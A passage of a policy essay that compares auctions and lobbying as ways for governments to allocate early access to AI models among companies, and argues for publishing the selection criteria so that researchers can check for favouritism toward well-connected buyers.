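so the trading firm wins with probability V₁ / (V₁ + V₂). If the place is worth $5 million to the trading firm and $500,000 to the software maker, the firm spends about $413,000, the software maker spends about $41,000, and the firm wins 91% of the time. In a rising auction it would win every time and pay about $500,000. The two methods favour the same buyer, but with lobbying the money goes to lobbyists instead of the developer, which could at least have used it to subsidise small defenders.

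Neither result reflects the interests of the people who drink the water. Officials could change that by giving more weight to applicants who protect the public. If each dollar of the software maker's lobbying counted as much as $40 of the trading firm's, the software maker would win 80% of the time. An honest official with a clear instruction to protect critical infrastructure might well use such a weighting. But if the criteria are unpublished, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are using it or weighting both companies' lobbying equally.

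Ordinary criminals should find it harder to lobby for approval than to win an auction, because a ransomware gang can make a large payment anonymously but can't easily send a delegation to meet officials. Spending money on lobbying also doesn't guarantee approval, as NSO Group's failure to get off the US Entity List suggests.

Harmful buyers are most likely to pass vetting when they are respectable and well connected. In the spyware trade, governments committed the worst abuses, and they had passed NSO's checks because they were governments. Officials who choose AI customers may similarly trust a surveillance contractor because their own agencies already use it. Anthropic, by contrast, is more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The American government is also a customer and gets access before anyone else under the voluntary framework. The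 public doesn't know what the government has agreed to do with the models.

Researchers could test the argument if the list were public. American lobbyists must report their clients and spending every quarter, so researchers could check whether trusted partners spent more on lobbying than similar companies that were left out. They could also compare how many people depend on each company's software. Even if the government kept the names secret, it could publish the criteria, the number of places and the share that goes to small defenders. That would give lobbyists less to sell without revealing what any agency knows about a particular applicant.
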